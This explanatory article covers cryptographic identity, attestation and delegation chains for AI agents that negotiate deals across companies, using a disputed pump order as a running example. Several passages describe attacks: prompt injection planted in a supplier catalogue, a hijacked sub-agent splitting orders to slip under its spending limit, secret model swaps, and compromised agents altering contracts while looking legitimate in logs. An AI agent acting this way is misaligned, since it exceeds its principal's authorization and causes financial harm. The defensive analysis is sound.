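# Cryptographic identities and signed commitments for AI agents that deal across organizations

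## Why are ordinary records not enough when two organizations' agents make a deal?

An AI agent is software built on a language model that acts for someone else, its principal, and can make agreements on the principal's behalf. When agents of different organizations make a deal, cryptographic identities and signed commitments let each side check whose agent it is dealing with and preserve evidence of the deal that an outsider can verify later. These techniques draw on older work in digital signatures, computer access control and contract law. Most of the protocols that apply them to AI agents are drafts or early releases.

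So far, in business negotiations, mostly only one side uses an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes agents from Pactum that negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set limits, and agents from HappyRobot that negotiate freight rates for firms such as DHL. Walmart's suppliers still use people to negotiate, and the freight carriers mostly do too. Reid and colleagues regard agents on both sides as a near-term extension of a system that already works.

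Suppose both sides use agents. A manufacturer lets its purchasing agent place orders of up to €20,000. The agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent and buys 40 pumps at €450 each, €18,000 in all, for delivery by 1 March. They agree that the supplier will take 2% off the price for each full or partial week of delay, up to 10%. The pumps arrive on 11 March, ten days late, which counts as two weeks, so the manufacturer deducts 4%, or €720, from the invoice.

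The supplier objects. Its log of the negotiation shows a due date of 15 March, which would make the pumps four days early, while the manufacturer's log shows 1 March and a discount for lateness. The supplier also says its sales agent had no authority to offer that discount.

The two organizations can disagree about a deal without either one lying. Reid and colleagues warn that a field labelled "deadline" can mean different things in two companies' systems, and that each agent then acts on its own reading without any error message. The supplier's software might treat a deadline of 1 March as the day the goods leave the warehouse, and add two weeks for delivery.

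### What the existing records prove

The order reached the supplier's server with an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request to gain access. The supplier had given this key to the manufacturer, so its use is some evidence that the manufacturer sent the order. But the key works for whoever has it. In *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write that static API keys do not prove identity, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. A contractor or a thief could have sent the same request. The key also isn't tied to the text of the order, so the server would accept it whether the date in the message was 1 March or 15 March. And the key is no evidence of the discount, because that came from the supplier's agent.

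The manufacturer's purchasing agent runs under a service account, a login for programs rather than people. Google Cloud warns in its guide to these accounts that they don't belong to any particular employee, and that its audit logs record which account took an action but not which application used the account. If the manufacturer's stock-control program shares the account with the purchasing agent, nobody can tell from the log which program ordered the pumps. Kalyanasundaram's *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* adds that service accounts have no designated owner, no expiry date and no link to a responsible party. Some companies instead let the agent work inside an employee's session, and then every log records the agent's actions as the employee's.

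Giving each application its own account, as Google Cloud recommends, fixes much of this inside the manufacturer. It helps the supplier little, because the supplier cannot see into the manufacturer's cloud and has to take the manufacturer's word for what the account did. Many companies have not done even that. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. These figures come from someone else's research, so they are a rough indication at best.

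Each company keeps its own log of the negotiation on its own machines, and its administrators can usually change it. If the two logs conflict on the due date, an arbitrator has no technical reason to prefer either.

Companies have long traded on records no better than these, and a sales manager and a buyer would probably settle a €720 dispute by phone. But human negotiators can be asked what they agreed to and why, and they more or less remember. Otsuka and colleagues note that agents by default keep no memory from one interaction to the next, so the records may be all that remains of the negotiation once the session ends.

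### Hashes, keys, signatures and credentials

Cryptography offers better records, and a handful of concepts carry most of the weight.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of data. The same text always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives a different one, and nobody has a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. If the manufacturer had computed the hash of the order on the day of the deal, a copy with 15 March in it would not match. But a hash doesn't show who computed it, and the supplier can just as easily compute one for an altered order.

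A *key pair* is two linked numbers: a private key, which the holder keeps secret, and a public key, which the holder gives to anyone who wants it. It is infeasible to work out the private key from the public one. The software that runs the supplier's sales agent would hold the agent's private key, and the manufacturer would have a copy of the public key.

A *digital signature* is a mark that only the holder of the private key can produce and anyone with the public key can check. To sign an order *m*, the sales agent's software takes the hash H(*m*) and combines it with the private key *sk*:

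σ = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*))

The manufacturer computes the hash again from the text it received and runs Verify(*pk*, H(*m*), σ) with the public key *pk*. The check succeeds only if someone used the matching private key on exactly that text. NIST's overview page *Digital Signatures* says a signature provides assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, from February 2023, adds that the recipient can use the signature as evidence before a third party. The advantage over an API key is that the manufacturer can check the supplier's signature but cannot forge it. If the manufacturer produces an order with the 1 March date, the discount and a valid signature from the supplier's agent, the supplier cannot plausibly claim that the manufacturer made it up.

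A public key is only a number, so the manufacturer has to know whose it is. A *certificate* is a signed statement that ties a public key to a name. In this case, an authority that the manufacturer trusts signs a statement that the key belongs to the pump supplier. A certificate is one kind of *credential*, which is a signed statement by an issuer about an agent or an organization. The manufacturer could issue its purchasing agent a credential that says it "may order goods for up to €20,000". The supplier would check the manufacturer's signature on it much as it checks a signature on an order. Kalyanasundaram argues that agents need such credentials once they cross an organizational boundary, because the two organizations share no identity system in which to look each other up.

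All this is meant to provide what security engineers call *non-repudiation*, which means having evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly deny having signed, sent or received something. The international standard on the subject (ISO/IEC, 2020) separates evidence of origin from evidence of submission, transport and delivery. In the pump example, suppose the supplier's agent sent a signed counter-offer with the date 15 March in it. The signature shows where the counter-offer came from, but the supplier would need something else to prove that it reached the purchasing agent, such as a receipt that the purchasing agent signed.

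### What the two companies already share

How much of this machinery a deal needs depends on the rules and systems the parties share. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

Under *singular governance*, one organization runs every agent. If the purchasing agent bought its pumps from another division of the same manufacturer, one company would control both agents' identities and logs, and its management could settle any dispute.

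In *federated governance*, several organizations accept a shared set of rules, which they negotiate among themselves or take from a mediating party such as a marketplace operator. Each organization still governs its own agents. The pump deal is an example if the two companies have a standing supply agreement.

*Open environments* have no such framework. The purchasing agent has found the supplier's agent on the web, and the purchasing agent's owner should assume the other side may be hostile until something has been verified. There may be no one with the authority to issue identities to both agents, and an agent that breaks a promise can return the next day under another name.

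An agent's tier depends on where its organization deploys it, not on how capable it is. Even a very simple purchasing agent is in the open tier if it operates on the open web.

Reid and colleagues use the term *broken attribution chain* for a failure that arises when agents from different organizations deal with each other. Attribution in their sense covers both which agent caused an outcome and which principal authorized that agent. Inside one company, this is largely a problem of record-keeping, and they consider the technology for linking agents to accountable principals mature. Between companies, each side logs its own agents' activity, and even if both logs are complete, the records needed to reconstruct events cannot be joined across the boundary. For example, the manufacturer's log might have message 7 of a session called "A31", and the supplier's log message 12 of a session called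 "pumps-feb", with nothing to show whether these are the same message.

Reid and colleagues think that a shared framework can now repair the chain. The framework must let any participant trace an agent to a verifiable principal and detect tampering in a common log, and each participant must sign the record of what its own agents did. They note that a signature records the participant's commitment to the accuracy of the entry but does not prove that the action happened. The supplier could still sign a log that gives the date as 15 March, but it could no longer switch to another date when that one became inconvenient.

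### Five questions in one dispute

Even if the chain were repaired, an arbitrator would have to decide several separate questions about the pumps, and evidence on one may be no help with another.

| Question | In the pump dispute | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | Did the supplier's sales agent send the offer, or someone else with its key? | Signatures and certificates |
| With what authority? | Was that agent allowed to offer a discount for late delivery? | A signed grant of authority from the supplier |
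| What was promised? | Was it 1 March or 15 March, and for arrival or for dispatch? | One text with defined terms and both signatures |
| What happened? | Did all 40 pumps arrive on 11 March? | Delivery notes, receipts and logs |
| What follows from a breach? | May the manufacturer keep the €720? | The contract and the applicable law |

Work on agent identity covers this list unevenly. Kalyanasundaram asks "who is acting, on whose authority, and within what limits", which covers the top two rows, and also calls for a separate audit trail for each agent, recording who acted, for whom, when and on which resource. Such a trail partly covers what happened. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), covers similar topics. In its call for comments on the paper, NIST (2026) listed identification,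 authorization, auditing and non-repudiation as topics for detailed questions. That list omits the consequences of a breach, which no identity system could supply because they depend on the contract and the law.

The questions are easy to confuse because a good answer to one makes the others look settled. A genuine signature on the discount does not prove that the supplier owes it. The supplier's complaint was about authority, which its agent may never have had or may have lost before the deal closed. Even a perfect record of the promise does not show what day a lorry reached the factory gate.

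A valid signature does not fully establish even who acted. It shows that someone or something used a particular private key to sign a particular text. A thief with a copy of the key can produce the same signature as the agent, and so can an agent that an attacker has taken over. Enterprise Security Tech, a trade publication, reports that guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners describes compromised agents that modify contracts or approve payments while looking legitimate in the audit logs.

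The "who" is also somewhat ambiguous. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the configured agent, the running process, and the authority that a principal has delegated. A company can run the same configured agent as thousands of processes at once. If all of the supplier's sales agents sign with one key, the signature on the pump order identifies the supplier's fleet but not the process that made the offer. The manufacturer also can't predict how an agent will behave just from knowing which agent it is. The same model can give different outputs for the same input, so even a sales agent correctly identified by its credential may offer a late-delivery discount on Monday and refuse one on Tuesday.

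## What does an agent's cryptographic identity prove?

The supplier's software asks the purchasing agent to identify itself before discussing pumps. The agent presents an identifier and proves that it controls the matching private key. How much the supplier learns from this depends on what the identifier refers to.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers for instances of AI systems, such as a particular chat session with Claude 3, each linked to information that others could look up. It compares them to aircraft identifiers, which pick out one Boeing 747 and can also lead to facts about other 747s. Later proposals attach identifiers to different things, from a bare key to a registered company.

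| The identifier refers to | For the purchasing agent | What the supplier learns |
|---|---|---|
| A key | A hash of the agent's public key | Whoever signed last week's messages had the same key |
| A running instance | One process in one container | Which of many identical copies is on the line |
| A configured agent | A hash of the model's name and the tool list | What the agent is able to do |
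| An operator | The person or account that deployed it | Whom to contact if it misbehaves |
| A legal entity | The manufacturer's registration number | Which company to invoice or sue |

The manufacturer can change one of these without changing the others. If it switches the purchasing agent to a cheaper model, the key, the operator and the company stay the same, so a supplier that checks only those three won't detect the switch.

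The simplest identifiers are derived directly from the key. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), an agent's identifier is the hash of its public key, so nobody can choose an identifier freely or use another agent's without that agent's private key. But replacing the key also changes the identifier. A company that replaced its keys every month would appear to be a new party each time, unless something else linked the old identifier to the new one. *ATI* does not cover key replacement.

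### From issue to revocation

*OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Fane, 2026) describes the full lifecycle of an agent's identity in unusual detail. It is a draft submitted by an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardizes internet protocols, and expires in February 2027.

The manufacturer's software generates a key pair for the purchasing agent and registers the public key with an identity provider, a server that creates and manages agent identities. The manufacturer keeps the private key in encrypted form. Someone also has to check that the person registering the key works for the manufacturer, because the agent's later signatures can be no more trustworthy than that check.

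The agent's identifier in Fane's scheme is "aim_" plus the first eight hexadecimal characters of the public key's hash. Eight characters allow about 4.3 billion identifiers, few enough that an attacker with ordinary hardware could generate keys until one produced the purchasing agent's identifier. Among roughly 77,000 agents, there is also an even chance that two share an identifier by accident. The supplier therefore can't rely on the identifier and has to compare the full public key with the one on record.

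**Challenge and response.** The supplier can't simply ask for the identifier, because anyone can copy it. It asks the identity provider for a challenge, which contains 32 random bytes, a second random value called a nonce, and an expiry time five minutes away. The purchasing agent's software signs a line of text with five parts:

challenge | agent's identifier | nonce | time of issue | time of expiry

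It sends back the signature and its public key. The supplier then makes five checks:

1. The signature is valid for this text and the public key in the response.
2. That public key is the one on record for this agent.
3. The challenge has not expired.
4. Nobody has used the nonce before.
5. The supplier trusts the identity provider that issued the challenge.

A fraudster can pass the first check by generating a key pair, signing the challenge and enclosing the new public key, because the signature will be valid. The July version of Fane's draft already listed the comparison with the registered key. The August version adds a warning that the signature doesn't cover the enclosed public key, and a reference to published test cases, including one with the wrong key.

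The nonce stops an attacker from replaying an old response, but it does not seem to stop a live relay. Suppose the purchasing agent contacts a fraudulent supplier. The fraudster opens a session with the real supplier in the manufacturer's name, receives a challenge, passes it to the purchasing agent and returns the signed answer to the real supplier. None of the five signed parts identifies the supplier, so the signature is valid in both sessions. The remedy is to sign something about the destination too, which an agent does with the "proof token" from WIMSE, the IETF's working group on workload identity. As Otsuka and colleagues describe it, the agent signs the address and method of each request along with the time and a nonce, and a stolen token is useless without the key.

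Passing the challenge shows that software with access to the private key responded within the last few minutes. The agent has to sign the order for 40 pumps separately.

**Rotation.** Companies replace keys regularly so that a stolen key works only for a limited time. Under Fane's scheme, the agent registers a new public key and the old one keeps working for seven days by default, so a negotiation that began under the old key can finish. A thief who has the old key can also use it during those seven days, so after a theft the manufacturer would have to eliminate the overlap or revoke the identity. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a proposed set of security protocols for agents, uses a stricter rule in which rotation revokes the old credential and ends every active session. This shuts out the thief but also cuts off the pump negotiation halfway through.

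A suspension is reversible. The identity provider might suspend the purchasing agent because it has connected to tool servers that aren't on its declared list, or because it is behaving differently from usual. Revocation is permanent, and Fane reserves it for agents that are confirmed to be compromised or that the organization has retired.

Either measure protects the supplier only if the supplier learns of it. Fane also defines a portable credential that the supplier can verify without contacting the registry. This is quick, but a credential received on Monday morning will still pass verification that afternoon, even if the manufacturer revoked the agent at noon. Short lifetimes limit the damage, and one of the draft's sample credentials lasts 24 hours.

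After revoking the stolen key, the manufacturer presumably still owes for pumps that its agent ordered before the theft. But a thief with the key can backdate a forged order to before the revocation, so the supplier needs independent evidence of when it received the signature.

### Who should hold the private key?

The model should never be given the key, because a language model cannot reliably keep secret anything in the text it works on. A key in the model's prompt would go to the model provider's servers and might end up in logs, and a message from a dishonest supplier could trick the model into printing it. The model also doesn't need the key, since ordinary software computes the signature.

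Zou and colleagues give the key to a separate component they call the kernel. The agent's own program receives only a handle, a reference it can use to request a signature. They describe three levels of protection: a file with restricted permissions for testing, the operating system's keychain for production, and protected hardware for the most sensitive uses. Token vaults apply the same idea to passwords and access tokens. Otsuka and colleagues explain that the vault either makes the outside call itself or gives the agent a short-lived token for that one call, so the agent never holds the underlying credential and cannot leak it.

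An attacker who takes over the purchasing agent can have it request signatures from the kernel, so the kernel should enforce its own rules, such as refusing to sign any order above €20,000. Keeping the key in the kernel still helps with recovery, because the attacker can't get any more signatures once the manufacturer has shut them out. A thief with a copy of the key could keep signing orders until every supplier had learned of the revocation.

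Other designs tie the key to a particular machine or person. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) binds agents' keys to hardware, and its survey of related work describes keys that are held in a security chip and work only while a verified user is present. Requiring someone to be present might suit a €2 million order, but it would defeat much of the purpose of an agent that buys pumps overnight.

### Four ways to issue an identity

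The supplier also has to decide whose statement about the key it will believe. Four families of systems answer this differently.

**X.509 certificates** secure most of the web. A certificate authority issues them, usually for a domain name. Zou and colleagues object that such a certificate doesn't show who built an agent or what code it runs. They consider adding fields for this information technically possible but awkward. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) does add such fields.

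**Decentralized identifiers** need no central registrar. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) defines one as an address that leads to a document with the subject's public keys. The subject creates the identifier from its own key, and issuers then give the subject *verifiable credentials*, which follow a standard format. Ramil and colleagues think central registration suits agents poorly, because people can copy and retire agents at machine speed across platforms that don't trust each other. But a fraudster can create ten thousand such identifiers just as easily. Only a credential can link an identifier to the manufacturer, so the supplier still has to trust an issuer.

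**Workload identities** name running software. In SPIFFE, a widely used standard, the name has the form spiffe://trust-domain/path. SPIRE, the standard's reference implementation, checks properties of the requesting process, such as its user account and a hash of its container image, before it issues a credential, so another program on the same machine can't get the purchasing agent's credential just by requesting it. Otsuka and colleagues rate workload identity as the most mature option for authentication and report that the payments company Block runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and the authorization standard OAuth together in production.

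*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies these identities to agents. The draft, published in July (IETF, 2026), relies on WIMSE and OAuth and defines no new protocols. The WIMSE working group had adopted it by September, but it is still some way from becoming a standard.

**The verifiable Legal Entity Identifier (vLEI)** is a signed credential that identifies a company by its Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that financial regulators use to tell companies apart. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation approves issuers, which give credentials to companies and to people who represent them. The purchasing agent would need a further credential that links it to the manufacturer's vLEI.

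| System | Root of trust | Offline checking | Revocation | Link to a legal entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X.509 certificate | Certificate authorities that the supplier already trusts | Yes, except for current status | The authority publishes a list or answers queries | A domain name, or a company name if the authority checked it |
| Decentralized identifier with credentials | The agent's own key, plus the issuer of each credential | Yes, with saved copies of the keys | The issuer updates a registry or status list | Only through a credential |
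| SPIFFE and WIMSE | The manufacturer's own identity server | Yes, with that server's public keys | Mostly by expiry, since credentials are short-lived | None built in |
| vLEI | The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation | Yes, except for current status | The issuer records it in a log | Direct |

For an €18,000 order, the supplier cares most about the last column, where SPIFFE, the most mature of these systems for software, offers nothing. The manufacturer could combine these systems by using SPIFFE among its own machines and signing the purchasing agent's public key with a company key that a vLEI or a vetted certificate covers.

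Many agents will offer much less than this. In Google's A2A protocol, an agent publishes an "Agent Card" that lists its skills, address and login requirements. The publisher may sign the card, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that the contents are self-declared. A dishonest operator can therefore sign a card that contains false claims.

### Is the right software behind the key?

Ramil and colleagues describe an attack that these systems would miss, in which an operator registers an honest agent, lets it build up a good reputation and then secretly swaps the model for a malicious one. SPIFFE wouldn't detect the swap because it identifies the container or machine, not the model's weights. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, regard this gap as a central open problem. They say current frameworks don't link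 the agent's identity, the authorization of a particular request and the program that executes it.

Ramil and colleagues argue that putting a hash of the model into the identity document would not reveal a changed model, because an outside issuer vouches for the hash and nothing compares it with the model that is running. The supplier needs evidence that the manufacturer cannot produce just by writing it into a document.

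#### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation gets that evidence from the processor. Many modern chips can run code in a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an isolated region that even the machine's operating system can't read or change. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones use TEEs for biometric login and that cloud providers sell them as "confidential computing".

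If the purchasing agent ran in such a region, the supplier would send a random number. The processor would hash the code and data loaded into the region and sign the resulting hash, called a *measurement*, along with the random number and the connection's public key. The supplier would then check the signature, whose key traces back to the chip maker, and compare the measurement with the value it expects. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the report should include the random number and the connection's key because they tie it to this conversation, so nobody can present a genuine report from another session.

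The measurement is only a hash of the agent's code. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* warns that attestation identifies code without showing that the code is harmless. The hash is informative only if someone has audited the source code and can rebuild exactly the same program from it. The manufacturer may not want to share the source code, because it contains the manufacturer's bargaining tactics. If the code stays secret, the manufacturer can prove that some program ran correctly but not that the program has any property the supplier cares about, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). That survey suggests auditing the code inside the protected region and using attestation to tie the audit's result to the code's hash. The supplier would then rely on the audit without seeing the code.

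*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence is only as strong as the chip's design, the freshness of the list of approved software and people's trust in the chip maker.

A more practical obstacle is that many agents don't run their own model, but send text to a model provider over the internet and act on the reply. *VET Your Agent* (2025) finds hardware attestation well suited to models that run locally but usually infeasible for remote ones, because the provider would have to modify its serving systems. Attestation could then cover the purchasing agent's program but not the model that decides what to pay for pumps. The provider could instead sign statements that link each request to its reply, as in *AEX* (2026). These statements don't prove which weights produced the reply or that the provider added no hidden prompt.

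#### Certificates that list the tools

An agent can also gain new powers without any change to its program, because the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to software tools, lets it add tools while it runs. Zhou describes an agent that is certified to write and test code and then acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Under the existing frameworks, its credentials stay valid.

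Zhou's *capability-bound certificate* is an X.509 certificate that also contains the model's provider, name and version and a hash of the agent's tool list:

H = SHA-256(list of [tool, version, code hash, permissions])

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and the list has a fixed format so that the same tools always give the same hash. Whenever the agent requests access, the verifier hashes the current list and compares the result with H. If the purchasing agent has gained a payment tool since the manufacturer issued its certificate, the hashes differ and the verifier refuses. The manufacturer then has to approve the new list and issue a new certificate. The hash excludes conversations and stored preferences because they change with every deal.

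The checks are fast. On an Apple M2, verifying a typical certificate chain took about 97 microseconds and hashing 100 tools took about 52. Zhou also ran seven attacks on a pipeline of five agents that made real calls to Anthropic's Claude models. The certificate checks caught five of the attacks, including one with an unlisted tool and one with altered tool code, and the framework's log and replay checks caught the other two. The 90 clean runs produced no false alarms. But Zhou designed both the attacks and the defences. In a separate set of tests, Zhou ran nine attacks only as unit tests, and acknowledges that these show that the algorithms are correct, not that they can withstand real attackers.

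One of the five successes depended on the operator reporting its model honestly. The check detected that the agent used Claude Haiku 4.5 although its certificate named Claude Sonnet 4, but it only compared names, so an operator who ran Haiku and reported Sonnet would have passed. The tool list has a similar problem. The supplier can hash only the list it receives, and a compromised agent could send the old one. Something outside the agent has to monitor which tools it uses. Zhou's prototype places a proxy in front of the tools, but in the pump deal the manufacturer would run that proxy, and the supplier would have to trust it.

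The verifier has no code to hash when a tool is closed-source, so Zhou hashes the tool's name, version and interface description instead. The tool's maker can therefore change what it does without changing the hash. If the list includes a tool that runs arbitrary code, the certificate correctly records that ability but shows little about what the agent will do with it.

The basic check also requires the manufacturer to show the supplier its complete tool list, which may be commercially sensitive. A variant that uses BBS+ signatures instead lets the agent prove selected facts about its certificate and hide the rest. Verification then takes 13.8 milliseconds, about 142 times as long, but still short compared with a call to a language model.

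Frequent updates are a smaller problem. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools that change weekly needs about 520 certificate operations a year, and suggests approving ranges of versions to reduce this number. This weakens the protection somewhat, because nobody has to approve each new version within a range.

#### InterSAGE's identity card

Zou and colleagues try to cover more of the agent's origins. Their *Agent Identity Card* binds four facts: who developed the agent, a hash of its code package, who operates it, and the context in which it runs, such as the customer account and region. A central registry signs the card:

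card = Sign(registry's key, agent's identifier ‖ public key ‖ maximum permissions)

The symbol ‖ means that the items are joined end to end. The identifier derives from the developer, the code package and the context. Zou and colleagues claim that an attacker who takes over the operator's systems still can't pose as a different developer or substitute other code, because each of the four facts has its own independently verifiable signature.

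The mechanism in *InterSAGE* supports a weaker claim. The registry verifies or records all four facts when it issues the card, so a supplier that accepts the card is mostly trusting the registry. The registry also checks the code hash at that point, and without attestation the supplier can't tell whether the same code is running three weeks later. The operator is a person identified by a login service such as Google or GitHub, not the manufacturer as a company. *InterSAGE* is a positioning paper that presents a design for the card and leaves proofs, benchmarks and deployment experience to later publications.

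### Why the same software can act differently

Even if all of this worked and the supplier knew exactly which code, tools and model it was dealing with, the purchasing agent could still be as inconsistent as the sales agent that offers a discount on Monday and refuses one on Tuesday.

A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, normally picking each piece partly at random. Operators can turn off the randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable piece. The outputs often still vary, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how a server groups requests. When two pieces are nearly tied, the rounding can determine which one the model picks, and all the text after it may differ.

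Zhou measured the effect on nine models at temperature zero by sending each the same prompts ten times and calculating the share of characters that matched, position by position, between pairs of answers. A score of 1 means identical text. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987, GPT-4.1 0.617 and Kimi K2.5 0.169. Answers from different models averaged 0.114, so by this measure two answers from Kimi were hardly more alike than answers from two different models. Zhou reports 5,400 calls, although nine models, 100 prompts and ten repetitions would make 9,000.

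The measure of matching characters is harsh because one extra word near the beginning shifts every later character, even though the two answers may mean the same thing. Answers from the same model averaged 0.71 on a measure of shared words, against 0.54 for matching characters. The requests also went through an intermediary, OpenRouter, so some of the variation may come from the hosting rather than the models. Still, small changes of wording can matter in a contract. "2% per week of delay" and "2% per started week of delay" differ by one word. If only full weeks count under the first, the difference is €360 for pumps that arrive ten days late.

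Rounding is probably the lesser problem. An agent's conduct depends on everything it reads, and the counterparty writes much of that. A supplier's catalogue could contain a hidden instruction to accept the list price, an attack called *prompt injection*. Zhou cites a set of recorded attacks on an undefended research assistant from Nvidia in which harmful content planted in search results got through every time. Zhou's certificates do not prevent this, and the accompanying log can only help trace it afterwards. A purchasing agent that follows such an instruction overpays for the pumps but still passes every identity check, because it has the same registered key, certified tools and attested code as before.

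## How does an agent show that its organization authorized the deal?

Identity checks show the supplier whose agent it is dealing with, but not whether the manufacturer allows that agent to spend €18,000. For that, the supplier needs evidence of a *delegation*, a principal's grant of limited authority to an agent. The agent may pass on part of that authority.

The manufacturer needs the same evidence from the supplier. If its purchasing agent had first asked for a signed grant covering late-delivery discounts of up to 10%, the supplier could hardly have disputed its sales agent's authority afterwards.

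### The chain behind the pump order

Suppose the manufacturer's authority to buy pumps passes through three grants before reaching the software that signs the order on the morning of 10 February. The purchasing agent has started a sub-agent to compare offers and place small orders.

| Grant | Signed by | Covers | Limit per order | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company to purchasing manager | The company | Equipment and parts | €100,000 | 31 December |
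| Manager to purchasing agent | The manager | Pumps and pump parts | €20,000 | 28 February |
| Purchasing agent to sub-agent | The purchasing agent | Pumps and pump parts | €5,000 | 10 February, 18:00 |

Each grant contains the public key of whoever receives it. The supplier can therefore work down the chain from a single key that it already trusts:

1. It takes the company's public key from a certificate or vLEI credential and verifies the first grant with it.
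2. That grant contains the manager's public key, which verifies the second grant, and so on to the end.
3. It checks that no grant has expired or been revoked, and that each holder had permission to delegate further.
4. It checks that no grant is wider than the one above it.
5. It uses the last key in the chain to verify the signature on the order, and checks that the order falls within the last grant.

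The fourth check enforces what Otsuka and colleagues call *scope attenuation*: each link may narrow the authority it received and never widen it. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández write the rule as

scope_k ⊆ scope_(k−1)

where scope_k is everything that the k-th grant permits. An agent at the end of a valid chain thus has the lowest limit and the earliest expiry date found anywhere in it.

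Now suppose the sub-agent finds the 40 pumps at €450 each and signs the order itself. All three grants carry valid signatures, none has expired, and the signature on the order matches the sub-agent's key. But the order totals €18,000 and the sub-agent's limit is €5,000, so the supplier should refuse it. The sub-agent received only part of the purchasing agent's authority, so it has to send the terms back to the purchasing agent, whose own grant covers them.

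A hijacked sub-agent could try to get round its limit. If it changes €5,000 to €20,000 in its grant, the purchasing agent's signature no longer matches the text. If it persuades the purchasing agent to sign a new grant for €50,000, the signature is valid, but the grant exceeds the manager's and fails the fourth check. However, the sub-agent could split the purchase into four orders of ten pumps, each costing €4,500, and every order would pass. This is because attenuation compares each grant with the one above it but doesn't add up what the agents spend. The grants therefore need a total limit as well as a limit per order, and the manufacturer has to track the total, since the four orders might go to different suppliers.

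Software can easily compare amounts and dates, but it can't tell whether "pumps" is narrower than "equipment" unless both companies use the same product codes. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that plain-language permissions are too ambiguous to enforce by themselves. They suggest that the manager describe the limits in ordinary words, a language model translate them into a structured policy, and the manager review the result before it takes effect. Ordinary software can then enforce the policy without interpreting anything.

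*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports a formal result that one unverifiable agent in a delegation chain undermines verification of every agent after it. If the supplier can't verify the purchasing agent, the sub-agent's valid signature is little evidence that the buyer authorized the deal.

### How the grants reach the supplier

Companies already delegate authority between programs with OAuth 2.0. In an example from South and colleagues, a person lets an online calendar read their itinerary from an airline. The person approves the request at an authorization server, which issues a token, and the calendar shows the token to the airline. An agent's token can name both the agent and the person it acts for. An extension called token exchange lets the purchasing agent trade its token for a narrower one, which it passes to the sub-agent.

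The manufacturer's server signs that final token, so the supplier has to trust the server about every earlier step in the chain. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles a single delegation well, but that no deployed standard lets an outsider verify a longer chain.

South and colleagues add a signature by the person who delegates. The manager logs in to an identity provider, registers the purchasing agent there and signs a *delegation token*. This token contains hashes of two other tokens, one that identifies the manager and one that describes the agent, so nobody can attach it to a different person or agent. It can also contain the agent's limits, an expiry time and an address where the supplier can check for revocation. Their framework covers the manager's delegation to the agent, but the supplier would need separate evidence that the company authorized the manager.

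The draft by Kasselman and colleagues takes the more conservative view that an agent is just another workload. Its model is called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). IDPro's *Assembly Required*, a first-hand account of how the draft came about, argues that the standards already exist and that nobody had put them together. Otsuka and colleagues credit AIMS with "dual-identity credentials". *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, a separate Huawei draft by Ni and Liu (2026) in the IETF's document format, describes such a credential, which cryptographically binds an agent's identity to its owner's. That would tie the purchasing agent to the manufacturer, but the supplier would still need to know how much the agent may spend.

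#### When the companies share no identity provider

All of this is easier inside one company. When the purchasing agent presents a token from the manufacturer's server, the supplier has no reason to trust that server unless the two companies have already arranged it. The IETF draft *AuthZ Sharing for Agents* (2026) notes that OAuth token exchange assumes either a single domain or an existing relationship. Companies can set up such relationships in pairs, which is called federation, but 200 manufacturers and 300 suppliers would need up to 60,000 of them. Kalyanasundaram adds that the identity provider must be online for every login and sees each one, which the companies may not want.

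Several drafts are meant to reduce the setup work. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts AIMS for platforms that host many agents. A service establishes trust in the platform once, using the platform's published keys, and doesn't need to register each agent. AAuth, another IETF draft, requires no registration. An agent's domain publishes its keys, and the agent signs every request. The supplier learns which domain the agent belongs to, but still has to find out which company owns the domain and what that company allows the agent to buy.

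With verifiable credentials, the supplier can check the manufacturer's signature on the grant without relying on a shared provider. Kalyanasundaram notes that the supplier needs a list of accepted issuers, but no prior dealings with the agent. South and colleagues also allow for this variant, but caution that credential systems would have to reproduce the well-tested methods that ordinary login systems have for renewing and revoking tokens.

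Proof's *x401* is a draft protocol for requesting these credentials over the web. When the purchasing agent first contacts the supplier's ordering page, the server returns a header that lists the credentials it requires and the issuers it accepts. The agent passes the request to a credential manager, a program that holds credentials on someone's behalf, and contacts the page again with the result attached. In the recommended mode, the supplier signs its request. This ties the result to that supplier, so a different supplier should reject it.

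Proof's launch announcement describes a service that verifies the issuer, claim, scope and action. Forkast, a news site, describes a chain from a verified human through a signed grant to the agent and the merchant. But the x401 specification leaves delegation documents optional and doesn't define their format, so the supplier can use x401 to ask for the purchasing agent's chain but needs another standard to read it.

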